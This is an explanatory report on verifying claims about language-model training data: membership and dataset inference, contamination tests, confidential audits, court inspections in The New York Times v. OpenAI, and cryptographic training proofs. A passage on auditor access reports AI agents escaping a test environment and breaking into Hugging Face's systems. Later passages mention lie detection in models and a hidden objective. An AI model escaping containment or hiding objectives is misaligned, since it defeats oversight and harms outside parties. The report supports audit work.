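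Another approach, Data Proportion Detection, does not use the tokenizer. It measures the mix of subjects in text the model generates and uses this to estimate the training mix (*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, 2026). The estimate relies on an assumed relationship between a model's data mix and its performance.

### Finding a website in a tokenizer

A tokenizer can also contain evidence of a particular website. Common words become tokens whichever sites a developer uses, but a rare string, such as an unusual product name, becomes a token only if it occurs often enough. If the tokenizer has a token for a rare string that a site uses constantly, the site may have supplied those occurrences. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced tests of this kind and found them more accurate for larger datasets.

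Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, measured how much of a site's text falls on rare tokens and compared the result with tokenizers they had trained without the site. Their benchmark contained 4,133 websites, half of them in the training text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the test had an AUC of 0.875, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen used site above a randomly chosen unused one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused sites, the test found 36.8% of the used ones.

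This test could help the owner of a site too small to appear on the EU's required list of web domains. But the tester has to know how the developer trained the tokenizer and have text from a similar range of sites. A match shows only that the developer probably used the site's text to build the tokenizer.

### Testing single documents

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) examined whether an outsider could tell that a record, such as a hospital discharge, had been in a model's training data. The usual test for a language model measures how well the model predicts a document, since models tend to be better at predicting text from their training data. One version, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. Another, Zlib, adjusts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the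 text, because repetitive text is easy to predict even if it wasn't in the training data.

Early results looked good because of how researchers had chosen the documents. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023, so a test could do well by telling older text from newer. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, using classifiers that had no access to a language model. With a 5% false-positive rate, the best published test found 43.2% of WikiMIA's members. Checking the dates mentioned in each text found 52.3%, and a classifier that only counted words found 94.7%.

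Simple classifiers of this sort beat the best published tests on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. Narrowing the gap in dates helped but did not solve the problem. One benchmark used research papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference whose submission deadline fell that month.

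*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) showed the same flaw by comparing older Wikipedia articles with articles written after 2023. The model had not trained on either group, but the tests still separated them.

Researchers can sometimes correct for such differences. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Even and colleagues (2026) first estimate from the text alone how likely each document is to be a member, then discount the part of the test's success that this estimate could explain. The correction works only if the two groups overlap enough, which they would not if all the members were books from before 2020 and all the non-members were from after 2023. The method measures how much a model leaks about its training data in general, so it would not settle whether the model had trained on one disputed article.

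The best current evidence comes from *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark largely removes the differences between members and non-members in advance. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with fully published training data. The benchmark matches members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality, and excludes non-members that share too many 13-word sequences with the training data. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

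They ran 15 tests that need no labelled examples and three that do. The best test of each kind had an average AUC of 0.68, and the 15 tests averaged 0.58. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, was the best of the 15. The tests improved as models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, but hardly at all from 13 billion to 32 billion. The average AUC was 0.56 on web pages and 0.52 on academic papers, so a journalist who tested one article would learn very little.

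When Shi and colleagues chose members at random without matching them, the AUC of individual tests changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of a simple prediction test by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. A tester therefore cannot assume that a badly matched comparison errs in a known direction.

These tests need the probability the model gives to each token, which many commercial services do not provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs only the text a model generates and checks how many of a document's word sequences appear in that text. But for closed OpenAI models, the researchers had to rely on benchmarks with the known date problem because few others existed.

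Tests also often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They imagine a court case in which an auditor accuses a developer, who responds by showing how often the auditor's test wrongly flags such non-members. This objection applies especially to news, since many newspapers print versions of the same agency report.

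### What would count as proof?

A convincing accusation that a model trained on a particular text needs a false-positive rate, which is how often the test would give the same result if the model had not trained on that text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders normally cannot measure this rate, because they would have to train the same large model many times without the disputed text, and they do not know what else was in the corpus.

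The paper describes three ways around the problem. One is to extract the text from the model, since a long and distinctive passage is unlikely to appear by chance. The other two are to watermark text or plant canaries, which are random strings, before publication. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in its web pages. If a model wasn't trained on those pages, the chance that it assigns the hidden string a higher probability than the other 999 is 1 in 1,000. The newspaper knows this false-positive rate because it made the random choice itself. It cannot do this for articles that developers have already collected, and a developer's cleaning code might remove the string.

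### Testing whole datasets

A publisher with thousands of articles can combine many weak signals. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.56 corresponds to an average difference of about 0.21 standard deviations between members and non-members. That is too small to show whether any one article was in the training data, but with 1,000 suspected articles and 1,000 unseen ones, the two averages would differ by about 0.21 × √(1,000/2), or 4.7 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

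A small difference in date or style grows in the same way. The publisher therefore needs unseen articles that closely match the suspected ones, and few publishers have set any aside. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that slight mismatches produce false accusations, and that a dishonest owner could create a mismatch on purpose. It proposes generating artificial articles for the comparison instead, but these may also differ from the real ones.

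Other methods work without the model's probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) compares a suspect model's answers with those of reference models. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) briefly trains the model further on part of the suspected dataset, through the developer's paid service if necessary, and examines how the model's output changes. Its evaluation on GPT-3.5 used BookMIA, whose non-members are all books first published in 2023 or later. Das and colleagues had reached an AUC of 0.914 on that benchmark by counting words, so a good score would be weak evidence that the method detects membership.

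A tester with access to a model's internals can look for associations between words and labels that the model may have learned from a particular dataset. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers, which assign labels such as "angry" or "happy" to a text. They measured how strongly each model linked thousands of keywords to each label and treated the resulting table as a fingerprint. They then trained a second model on the suspected dataset alone and checked how closely its fingerprint matched the first model's.

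The method had an AUC of 0.98 for datasets about emotions, 0.95 for medical abstracts and 0.91 for English written by non-native speakers. The tests used models with 14 million parameters, further trained on mixtures of three to five datasets, so the results don't show that the method would find one archive in a pretraining corpus. Gobeajă and colleagues also found that a random half of a dataset leaves nearly the same fingerprint as the whole, so a similar dataset that the developer never used might match too. They describe their results as "statistical evidence rather than definitive proof".

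### Testing for benchmark questions

Some contamination tests show a model the start of a benchmark question and check whether it can supply the rest. Others ask it to pick the original wording from several paraphrases, or measure how little its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Shi and colleagues evaluated four such tests and found average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing.

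The ordinary prediction tests detected purpose-built mathematics problems, an important kind of benchmark, much more easily than any other text, and the number of copies in the training data did not explain why. Part of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was in OLMo 2's training data. Zlib separated those problems from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99 for the largest. On mathematics from web forums, the better tests averaged only 0.61, so a clean result on one kind of benchmark is weak evidence about another.

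To use such a test, an outsider needs unseen questions of the same style and difficulty. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) avoid this requirement in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. The order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Comparing the two gives a test with a known false-positive rate, as a canary does. The test would not detect contamination from a newspaper that had printed a few of the questions separately.

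The invented newspaper study would be easier for outsiders to check than most, because the team could release both of its models. Ben could measure how much better the second model predicts the reading test than the first does, then repeat the comparison on newly written questions. If the licensed news had contained the test, the improvement should be much larger on the old questions than on the new ones. Comparing two models on the same questions largely cancels out differences in difficulty, but Ben would still need new questions that resemble the old ones.

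### Can a test show that a source list is complete?

Shen and colleagues separate two things an outsider might verify about a disclosure: whether the developer used the data it listed, and whether it listed all the data it used. The second is much harder because every test looks for a specific source that the tester must first name. A tester can check whether the training data included a particular newspaper, but can't check for a private archive that the developer bought and the tester has never heard of.

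Testing every plausible candidate does not work either. Suppose a developer used 50 undeclared websites, and an outsider tests them along with 99,950 unused ones. At the accuracy that Jain and colleagues report, the test would flag about 18 of the 50 and about 1,000 of the others. The developer would have used fewer than 2% of the flagged sites, and the test would miss about 32 of the 50. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the undeclared sites.

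One sound positive result, such as a canary from an unlisted newspaper, is enough to show that a list is incomplete. The tests cannot show that a list is complete, however many come back negative, because they miss many sources and cannot cover unknown ones. Estimates of the mix are limited in the same way. When Hayase and colleagues left some languages out of their calculation, the method could not identify the missing languages, and its estimates for the rest became less accurate.

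The more specific a report is, the more a positive result can refute. If a developer names the 40 newspapers it trained on, finding a 41st contradicts the list, whereas any newspaper would be consistent with a report that says only "licensed news, 5%". Alibaba named none of the corpora behind its 60 billion tokens of general text, so proving that they included a particular novel would not contradict its report.

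## How does a confidential audit work?

An auditor who can open the corpus can check it for sources the developer left off its list, while someone who tests only the finished model has to guess what those might be. Confidential audits of pretraining corpora have no standard procedure, but a developer could borrow much of one from economics journals, research libraries and courts, which already let outsiders check data that the public may not see.

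### Four claims an audit can test

Suppose the newspaper team asks an auditor, Dora, to check its study. She could test four separate claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What Dora examines | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Composition: 5% of the tokens came from 40 licensed newspapers | The manifest, the token counts, a random sample of documents | Whether the model was trained on these files |
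| Lawful sourcing: the team had the right to train on the text | Contracts, delivery records, download logs | Whether a court would read the contracts the same way |
| No test data: the reading test is not in the corpus | A search of the whole corpus | Rewordings that the search missed |
| Reproduction: adding the news raised the score by three points | The code and data, run again | Whether news helps other models |

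Lawful sourcing is the hardest of the four to check from the text, because an article looks the same whether or not somebody paid for it. Shen and colleagues expect that even regulators would struggle to verify that a developer had licensed everything, and might have to rely on complaints from owners. Even a contract may not be enough to show that data were lawfully sourced. The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading economics journals, adopted a policy on questionable data after its editors received papers that used such data. Its explanation of the policy, AEA (2023), gives the example of researchers who buy data from a third party when the real owner does not sell the data. Dora would therefore have to trace the articles back to the newspapers rather than rely on the vendor's invoice.

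Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the composer Ed Newton-Rex launched in January 2024, certifies only that training data was lawfully sourced. A company submits a written description of its data and its rights to them, and pays an annual fee, which at launch ranged from $500 to $6,000 depending on revenue. The first nine certified companies included Bria AI, whose summary scored well under the EU template. The certificate is useful to rightsholders, but it does not show whether a model's test scores are sound, and a written submission is weaker evidence than an inspection of the files.

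### Who appoints and pays the auditor?

In economics, the journal usually appoints the checker. The American Economic Association (AEA) employs a data editor, whose team runs the code behind each paper to see whether it produces the published results. The data editor can also ask an outsider to do this. Under the AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications*, the outsider must have had no part in the research, must disclose any conflicts of interest, and may not take code or instructions directly from the author. The outsider works from the written instructions deposited with the paper and reports any contact with the author.

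The French non-profit cascad does such checks for journals and individual researchers. It lists every discrepancy it finds, but the journal's data editor decides whether the paper passes, as cascad's co-founder Pérignon explains in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*. One reason is that cascad may not know the field's standards. It promises its best efforts but accepts no liability if the results later turn out not to be reproducible.

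Researchers who volunteer for an audit normally pay for it themselves. For compulsory audits, Pérignon proposes that journals and research funders share the cost. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and the auditor may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. A conference could reduce this pressure by assigning the auditor and collecting a fixed fee from the developer before the audit starts.

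An auditor can also lose independence through the terms of access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Even honest investigators working under such terms may miss what lies outside the agreed questions.

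### How can an auditor get legal access?

Dora also needs a legal right to see the articles. The AEA Data Editor tells authors to read their licences and non-disclosure agreements before sharing data, and warns them not to hand over data they have no right to transfer, even for a check. Dora could get her own licence from the newspaper archive, rely on a copyright exception for verification where the law provides one, or ask the supplier for permission.

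The first route works well in France. A public body called CASD gives researchers secure access to confidential records from the national statistics institute, the central bank and several ministries. The national committee on statistical confidentiality has accredited cascad's staff, so they can check papers based on these records without a new application from each journal. This saves a lot of work because the papers are spread across many journals. Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles using CASD data in 91 journals.

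For other data, the AEA's team often uses private copies. Authors can sign a non-disclosure agreement with the data editor and supply the files directly. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Using Restricted-Access Data*, the team keeps these files in one folder on a restricted drive so that it can track and delete them as the agreement requires.

Even an established service cannot always get access to restricted data. Vilhuber (2026), the AEA's data editor, reports in *TRACE* that the AEA's team assessed 384 papers in 2025, and that 62% of them used data with restrictions on access. The team obtained private access for 45% of the restricted-data papers, which left about a third of all 384 papers with restricted data it could not access privately. Researchers about to license a newspaper archive can avoid this problem by asking for a clause that gives an auditor access. The supplier will probably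 agree more readily while negotiating the sale than two years later.

### What has to be frozen before the audit?

A team that knows what the auditor will look at can fix only that part. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements they would have found. The regulators saw a cleaner library, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on its advertisers.

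A company may need to change very few answers to hide bias from an auditor. Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who tests whether a company's model favours one of two groups of people by sending it 200 queries about each. The company can hide a difference of one percentage point by changing two answers. If the auditor secretly knew the true answers to 20 of the 400 queries, the chance of catching at least one of the changes would still be below 10%.

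One way to deter a company from falsifying its answers is to make it answer many more queries than the auditor needs. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones. To be confident of passing, a company that cheats has to falsify answers throughout the larger set, which makes it much more likely to be caught.

The protocol tests a model's answers, but Dora can apply the same idea to documents. Before she chooses any, the team writes a manifest with a hash of every file and gives her a hash of the manifest as a commitment. The team also freezes its code, its token counts and the exact wording of its claims. Dora then draws her sample using a random number that neither side could have predicted, such as the result of a public lottery held after the freeze.

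An audit is much harder to cheat if the team has to commit to the whole corpus before it learns which documents Dora will read. Suppose 1% of a corpus of 100 million documents is unlicensed. If the team knows in advance which 3,000 documents Dora will read, it has to replace only about 30 to hide the unlicensed ones from her. If it must commit first, it has to replace all one million.

The sample must also stay fixed. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers obtained an order for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In a motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it let more than a million of the selected conversations be deleted and substituted others. They say it replaced a further 731,402 after a processing error. If the missing conversations differed from their replacements, the sample no longer represents the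 full set of conversations it was drawn from. The publishers claim it now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched news articles from the web. OpenAI rejects the motion's account of its conduct.

Dora should never accept a substitute for a missing document. She should count the document as missing and report how many are missing, because someone may have removed a file after the freeze to keep her from reading it.

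Freezing the files does not prove that the team trained its model on them. To establish that, Dora would have to repeat the training or rely on a cryptographic proof.

### Where does the inspection take place?

US courts have worked out detailed rules for inspecting training data. In September 2024, OpenAI agreed to let a group of authors inspect its datasets at its San Francisco office on a computer with no network connection. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) gives the terms. Visitors had to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes but not copy any training data into them. A federal magistrate judge in California adopted the protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). A few months later, another court ordered a developer to produce a training dataset and told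 the parties to file a security plan under seal, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

The same arrangement led to two years of argument in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and proposed that the publishers search it themselves in a room in San Francisco. The publishers' lawyers and experts flew across the country to do so. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress.

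By November 2024 the publishers' lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). Then OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI blames a setup change that the Times had requested. It says the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage, but that no data were lost and the Times only had to rerun its searches. The publishers instead spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

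The publishers now allege that OpenAI could always search its training data and had already searched it for their articles. OpenAI replied in August 2026 that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", and defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

After two years of inspection and argument, the two sides have not agreed on a result. The publishers count 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI stresses that it found only 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations (PPC Land, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*). The first number measures what went into the model, and the second measures what came out. In September 2026, both sides asked the judge to decide central questions without a trial. They were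 still waiting for a decision when Rijo (2026) reported on the case on 2 November in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Opponents in a lawsuit have little reason to make things easy for each other, so an audit that both sides want should go more smoothly. But Dora would be wise to settle the practical details in advance. A proposed order for inspecting OpenAI's source code, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), covers many of them:

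- Inspectors give five business days' notice and leave their phones outside.
- They may request software if they supply it at least seven days ahead, and the owner may not refuse unreasonably.
- The owner may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
- Up to three outside experts may take part.
- Inspectors may print no more than 50 consecutive pages of code.

The limit on watching is particularly useful, because it makes it harder for the owner to learn what the inspectors are searching for.

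HathiTrust's research centre developed a more convenient system for its scanned books, called a data capsule. Each researcher gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the centre's servers and has two modes. In maintenance mode, the researcher can go online and install software but cannot open the protected books. In secure mode, she can analyse the books but cannot go online. Staff review whatever she wants to take out to make sure it does not reproduce the text. Dora could install her own search tools in such a capsule without asking the newspaper team, and nobody would have to fly to San Francisco.

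### How much can a random sample show?

Dora cannot read 100 million documents, so she checks a random sample against the manifest. Suppose she reads 3,000 documents and every one comes from the stated source. If a share p of the corpus were wrong, the chance of drawing 3,000 correct documents in a row would be:

(1 − p)^3,000

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so Dora can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the documents are wrong. In a corpus of 100 million, that still allows 100,000 wrong documents, which could include the entire archive of a small newspaper.

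Dividing 3 by the number of documents in the sample is a quick way to get the same answer. The table applies this to a corpus of 100 million documents, assuming that Dora finds no errors and needs two minutes per document.

| Documents read | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong documents still possible | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 hours |
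| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 | 10,000 hours |

Lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as much reading, and the last row would take one person about five years. The limits also assume that Dora recognises every error she sees. If she notices only half, perhaps because an unlicensed copy looks just like a licensed one, the limit for 3,000 documents doubles to 0.2%. If she recognises every error and finds three in 3,000 documents, the limit is about 0.26%, or 260,000 documents.

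The auditor can learn more from the same number of samples by drawing them all from the disputed part of the corpus. If the licensed articles average 500 tokens, the team's 5 billion tokens of news amount to 10 million articles. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole corpus would include only about 300 of them, so up to 1% of the news, or 100,000 articles, could come from elsewhere undetected. If she draws all 3,000 from the licensed news, that limit falls to 10,000 articles.

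Sampling works better for checking composition, where a small error does little harm. If 5% of the 3,000 sampled documents are news, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to catch a team that reported 5% when the real share was 10%.

If the claim is about tokens, though, Dora has to sample by token. A random sample of 3,000 documents from de la Rosa and colleagues' Norwegian corpus would include only about 12 of the publisher-controlled books. If Dora instead picked 3,000 random positions in the text and looked up the document at each one, about 660 would fall in those books, because the books are much longer than the other documents.

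A random sample is almost useless for finding test questions. If ten articles in the corpus of 100 million documents had printed questions from the reading test, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.03% chance of including any of them. Dora needs a program that searches the whole corpus, first for word sequences shared with the test and then for passages with a similar meaning. She can read the matches herself.

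The auditor can also measure how well her search detects test questions in the training data. Before searching the real corpus, she could add 100 reworded test questions to a copy and count how many the program finds. If it finds 80, readers know that a clean result does not rule out a few paraphrases. Few published contamination checks include such a figure, although any developer could produce one without revealing licensed text.

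### What does it cost to reproduce a result?

Economics has the most experience reproducing results from confidential data. To get a certificate from cascad for work done at CASD, a researcher sends cascad the paper, the code and a file of instructions. CASD sets up a virtual machine with the data and code, and gives one reviewer access until the check is finished. The reviewer runs the code and compares every table and figure it produces with those in the paper.

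The process should take no more than four weeks, according to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*. It costs €500. CASD subsidises a project's first certificate, and later ones cost a further €2,000 for the virtual machine. Much of the work is recreating the researcher's computing environment, with the same version of every program.

The AEA's operation is much larger. Its team has written 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts and now handles about 400 articles a year, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training. Even so, the data editor expects the association to cut the budget in the coming years. Pérignon cites an estimate that 12 leading economics journals would pay an average of $763 per paper if each had its own team and $330 if they shared one.

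These checks find real problems. In one project, 168 research teams answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. When cascad ran their code on the same raw data, it got exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Vilhuber cites a higher rate from a study of recent work, which could reproduce 85% of 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023, though it needed more than 3,500 researchers and left out restricted data.

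Repeating the work behind a language model would cost far more than repeating the analysis in an economics paper. At an assumed $2 an hour, repeating the 270,000 hours of processing behind the Norwegian study would cost $540,000. Dora could save most of that by checking less. For example, she could train small versions of the newspaper team's two models, or use the finished models and repeat only the reading test. Repeating only the test is cheap and would catch a scoring mistake, but not a mistake in the training.

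Dora would also need a looser standard of success than an economist would, because chance alone could easily turn the team's three-point gain into one point or five. She and the team should therefore agree before the re-run how many models she will train and what range of gains would count as confirmation. Otherwise they may argue about these terms once they know the result.

### What may the auditor publish?

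When Dora finishes, someone has to check that her findings contain no licensed text. In most research centres, the body that holds the data does this. If the newspaper team did it, the team could also remove findings it disliked.

Removing too much can make evidence useless, even when there is a good reason for caution. Before OpenAI gave the publishers the 20 million conversations, it used an AI tool to hide personal information, which it said was to protect its users' privacy. It made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. According to the News Plaintiffs, the judge called the result "unusable". Dora could avoid this kind of dispute by agreeing on the rules in advance. For instance, the rules could allow the release of counts and source names but no passage longer than ten words. A third party, such as the archive's owner, could apply the rules, and Dora could report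 how many findings the third party removed.

Certificates often omit details of how the check was done. Vilhuber points out that readers of existing certificates may not know whether the authors helped, whether the machine was connected to the internet, or whether the checker changed the code. Two services may therefore issue similar certificates for quite different checks.

TRACE, the system Vilhuber and colleagues are developing, would record these details in a standard form. The record would list the files at each stage with their hashes, describe what software or person changed them, and include the digital signature of the organisation that did the work. The signature confirms that the organisation followed the process it describes, but not that the analysis is correct or that the package of files is complete.

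For the newspaper study, a careful certificate might say something like this:

The conference appointed the auditor, and the team paid a fixed fee. The auditor drew 3,000 of the 10 million licensed articles at random from the manifest with the hash given below. She found 2,998 in the supplier's delivery records, and two files were missing. A search of the whole corpus found no questions from the reading test. The same search found 80 of the 100 reworded questions she had planted. She did not repeat the training or see the contracts with individual newspapers.

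The last sentence may be the most useful to a reader because it prevents the team from advertising the certificate as proof of claims Dora never tested.

Readers can't repeat a confidential audit, so they have to trust the reviewer more than they would trust an ordinary paper's author. It helps to keep the evidence. After a check, cascad and CASD seal and archive the environment with its data, documentation and code, so a second reviewer could open it if somebody challenged the first. A newspaper licence might require the team to delete everything on expiry. The supplier could then keep the sealed copy, since it already owns or controls the articles.

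### Do researchers answer requests for data?

Many papers say that their data are available on request. This is simpler than an audit, but researchers often do not honour the offer. In a 2022 study, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak asked for the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers that had promised to share them on request. They received 254 replies (14%) and 122 sets of data (6.8%).

Economics and the other social sciences do better, but still not well. Vilhuber cites a large 2026 study in which researchers could get data for only 30% of the articles. They tried to reproduce 24% of the articles, and 74% of those attempts succeeded at least approximately. Most of the articles that were not reproduced therefore dropped out before anyone could run their code.

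Neither study measured requests for language-model corpora. A developer with a restrictive licence may have a better reason for not sharing the data than a biologist who has lost a spreadsheet, but in both cases the person asking does not receive the data.

The American Economic Association no longer accepts most offers to share data on request. Its *Data and Code Availability Policy* says such offers are generally not acceptable if the authors decide who gets the data. The authors have to explain why they cannot publish the data, and say whether they can give a private copy to the data editor or an appointed checker. A machine-learning conference could adopt the same rule for audits. The newspaper team would then name the body that decides on access, the conditions, and a date by which applicants get an answer, instead of promising to consider requests.

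### Would audits of AI companies include training data?

Hardly any developer has publicly named an outsider who inspected its corpus, and Islam and Zaman found no example in 41 model releases.

Most proposals for auditing AI companies focus on the finished model and on how the company manages risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for the most advanced systems. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and relies mainly on querying several versions of the model. A second-level audit takes months, and the auditors also interview staff, read internal safety documents, and see samples of the training logs and "subsets of training data". If the company selects the subset, the auditors learn what the data look like, but they cannot use the sampling arithmetic to put a limit on what is missing.

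Goyal and colleagues measured how much different resources help an auditor. They varied access to a model's internal workings, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own analysis program. They use "data" to mean the queries and responses, not the training corpus.

Auditors estimating whether a model favoured one group of people gained most from more queries and a larger program. To detect whether a developer had swapped in a false answer, they needed to see inside the model. With only the final yes-or-no answers, they did no better than chance at this, however many queries they made.

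Auditors detected lies by language models slightly better with 100 responses and a view of one internal layer (AUC 0.92) than with 3,000 responses alone (0.90). With 3,000 responses and one layer, the AUC reached 0.98. But detectors trained on one kind of lie did much worse on others. With full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies that refuse one kind of access could sometimes offer another. This probably won't work for claims about a corpus. Dora could query a model any number of times and still not learn whether a contract covers an article, or whether an unnamed archive supplied 3% of the text. Goyal and colleagues say that others could extend their method to training data, but have not done so themselves. They cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team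 that could only query the model did not.

In early December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The reported terms do not mention training data, and an auditor could probably assess a company's controls without seeing the training data. To check even the first of Dora's four claims, the auditors would need at least the second level of access in *Frontier AI Auditing* and the right to choose the documents themselves.

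## Can cryptography prove claims about data nobody may see?

Dora's audit of the newspaper team's files cannot show that the team trained its model on them, and few auditors could afford to repeat the training to find out.

Cryptographers are trying to produce evidence using fewer resources. They must fix the contents of the corpus without revealing them, then show that training on this corpus and nothing else produced the model. The first task is easy, but the second is practical only if the verifier trusts a particular program or chip.

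### How does a developer commit to a corpus?

A developer could publish a single hash of its manifest, but an outsider would then need the entire manifest to check one document against it. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this problem. Suppose the corpus contains four documents, A, B, C and D, and H is a hash function. The team hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

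a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)

e = H(a, b), f = H(c, d)

root = H(e, f)

The team publishes only the root. To prove later that C was in the corpus, it gives Dora document C and the hashes d and e, but not documents A, B or D. She hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f. If the result equals the published root, C was in the corpus when the team published the root, because nobody can feasibly find a different document that leads to the same root.

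The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, so it stays short even for a large corpus. For 10 million articles, the team would send 24 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

Dora does learn d, the hash of D, and could try to identify D by hashing guesses. The team can prevent this by adding a different secret random string to each document before hashing it, and revealing the string only for documents it opens.

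Proving that a document is absent is harder. If the team sorts the documents' hashes before building the tree, it can show the two neighbouring hashes that the missing document's hash would fall between. To check this, Dora has to compute the missing document's hash herself, and she can't do that if the team has added secret strings. The proof also rules out only an exact copy.

### Linking the corpus to the model

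*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of model weights.

In an earlier scheme called proof of learning, the developer saves checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, so that a verifier can repeat some of the training steps. Choi and colleagues added two checks that require less computation. The developer commits to the random seed before training. The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the text the model was just trained on, because models briefly overfit to recent text.

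This second check is weak against added data because a model can overfit to every declared document and also to some undeclared ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also notes that the protocol does not work when a developer cannot know all the data before training, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions.

The table compares three current approaches.

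| Approach | What the verifier still has to trust | Largest model tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed record of training, with random checks | A program that runs on the developer's own computers | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time |
| Secure hardware | The chip makers and their software | 43 billion parameters, in a test of speed only | 11–13% more training time in most tests |
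| Zero-knowledge proofs | Standard cryptographic assumptions | 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times the training time |

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical system for recording a training run. A language model learns through many small updates, each based on one batch of text. For every update, the system adds an entry to a record called the tape. The entry contains hashes of the batch and fingerprints of the model's state before and after the update. It also contains a hash of the previous entry and a signature, so the developer cannot remove or reorder entries later.

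A dishonest developer might record one batch on the tape and train on another. To deter this, the system computes a random number from each entry after the developer has committed to it. About 1% of these numbers trigger a check, in which the system repeats the update and compares the results. The developer therefore cannot choose to cheat only on updates that won't be checked.

If each false update has a 1% chance of exposure, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is:

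1 − 0.99^k

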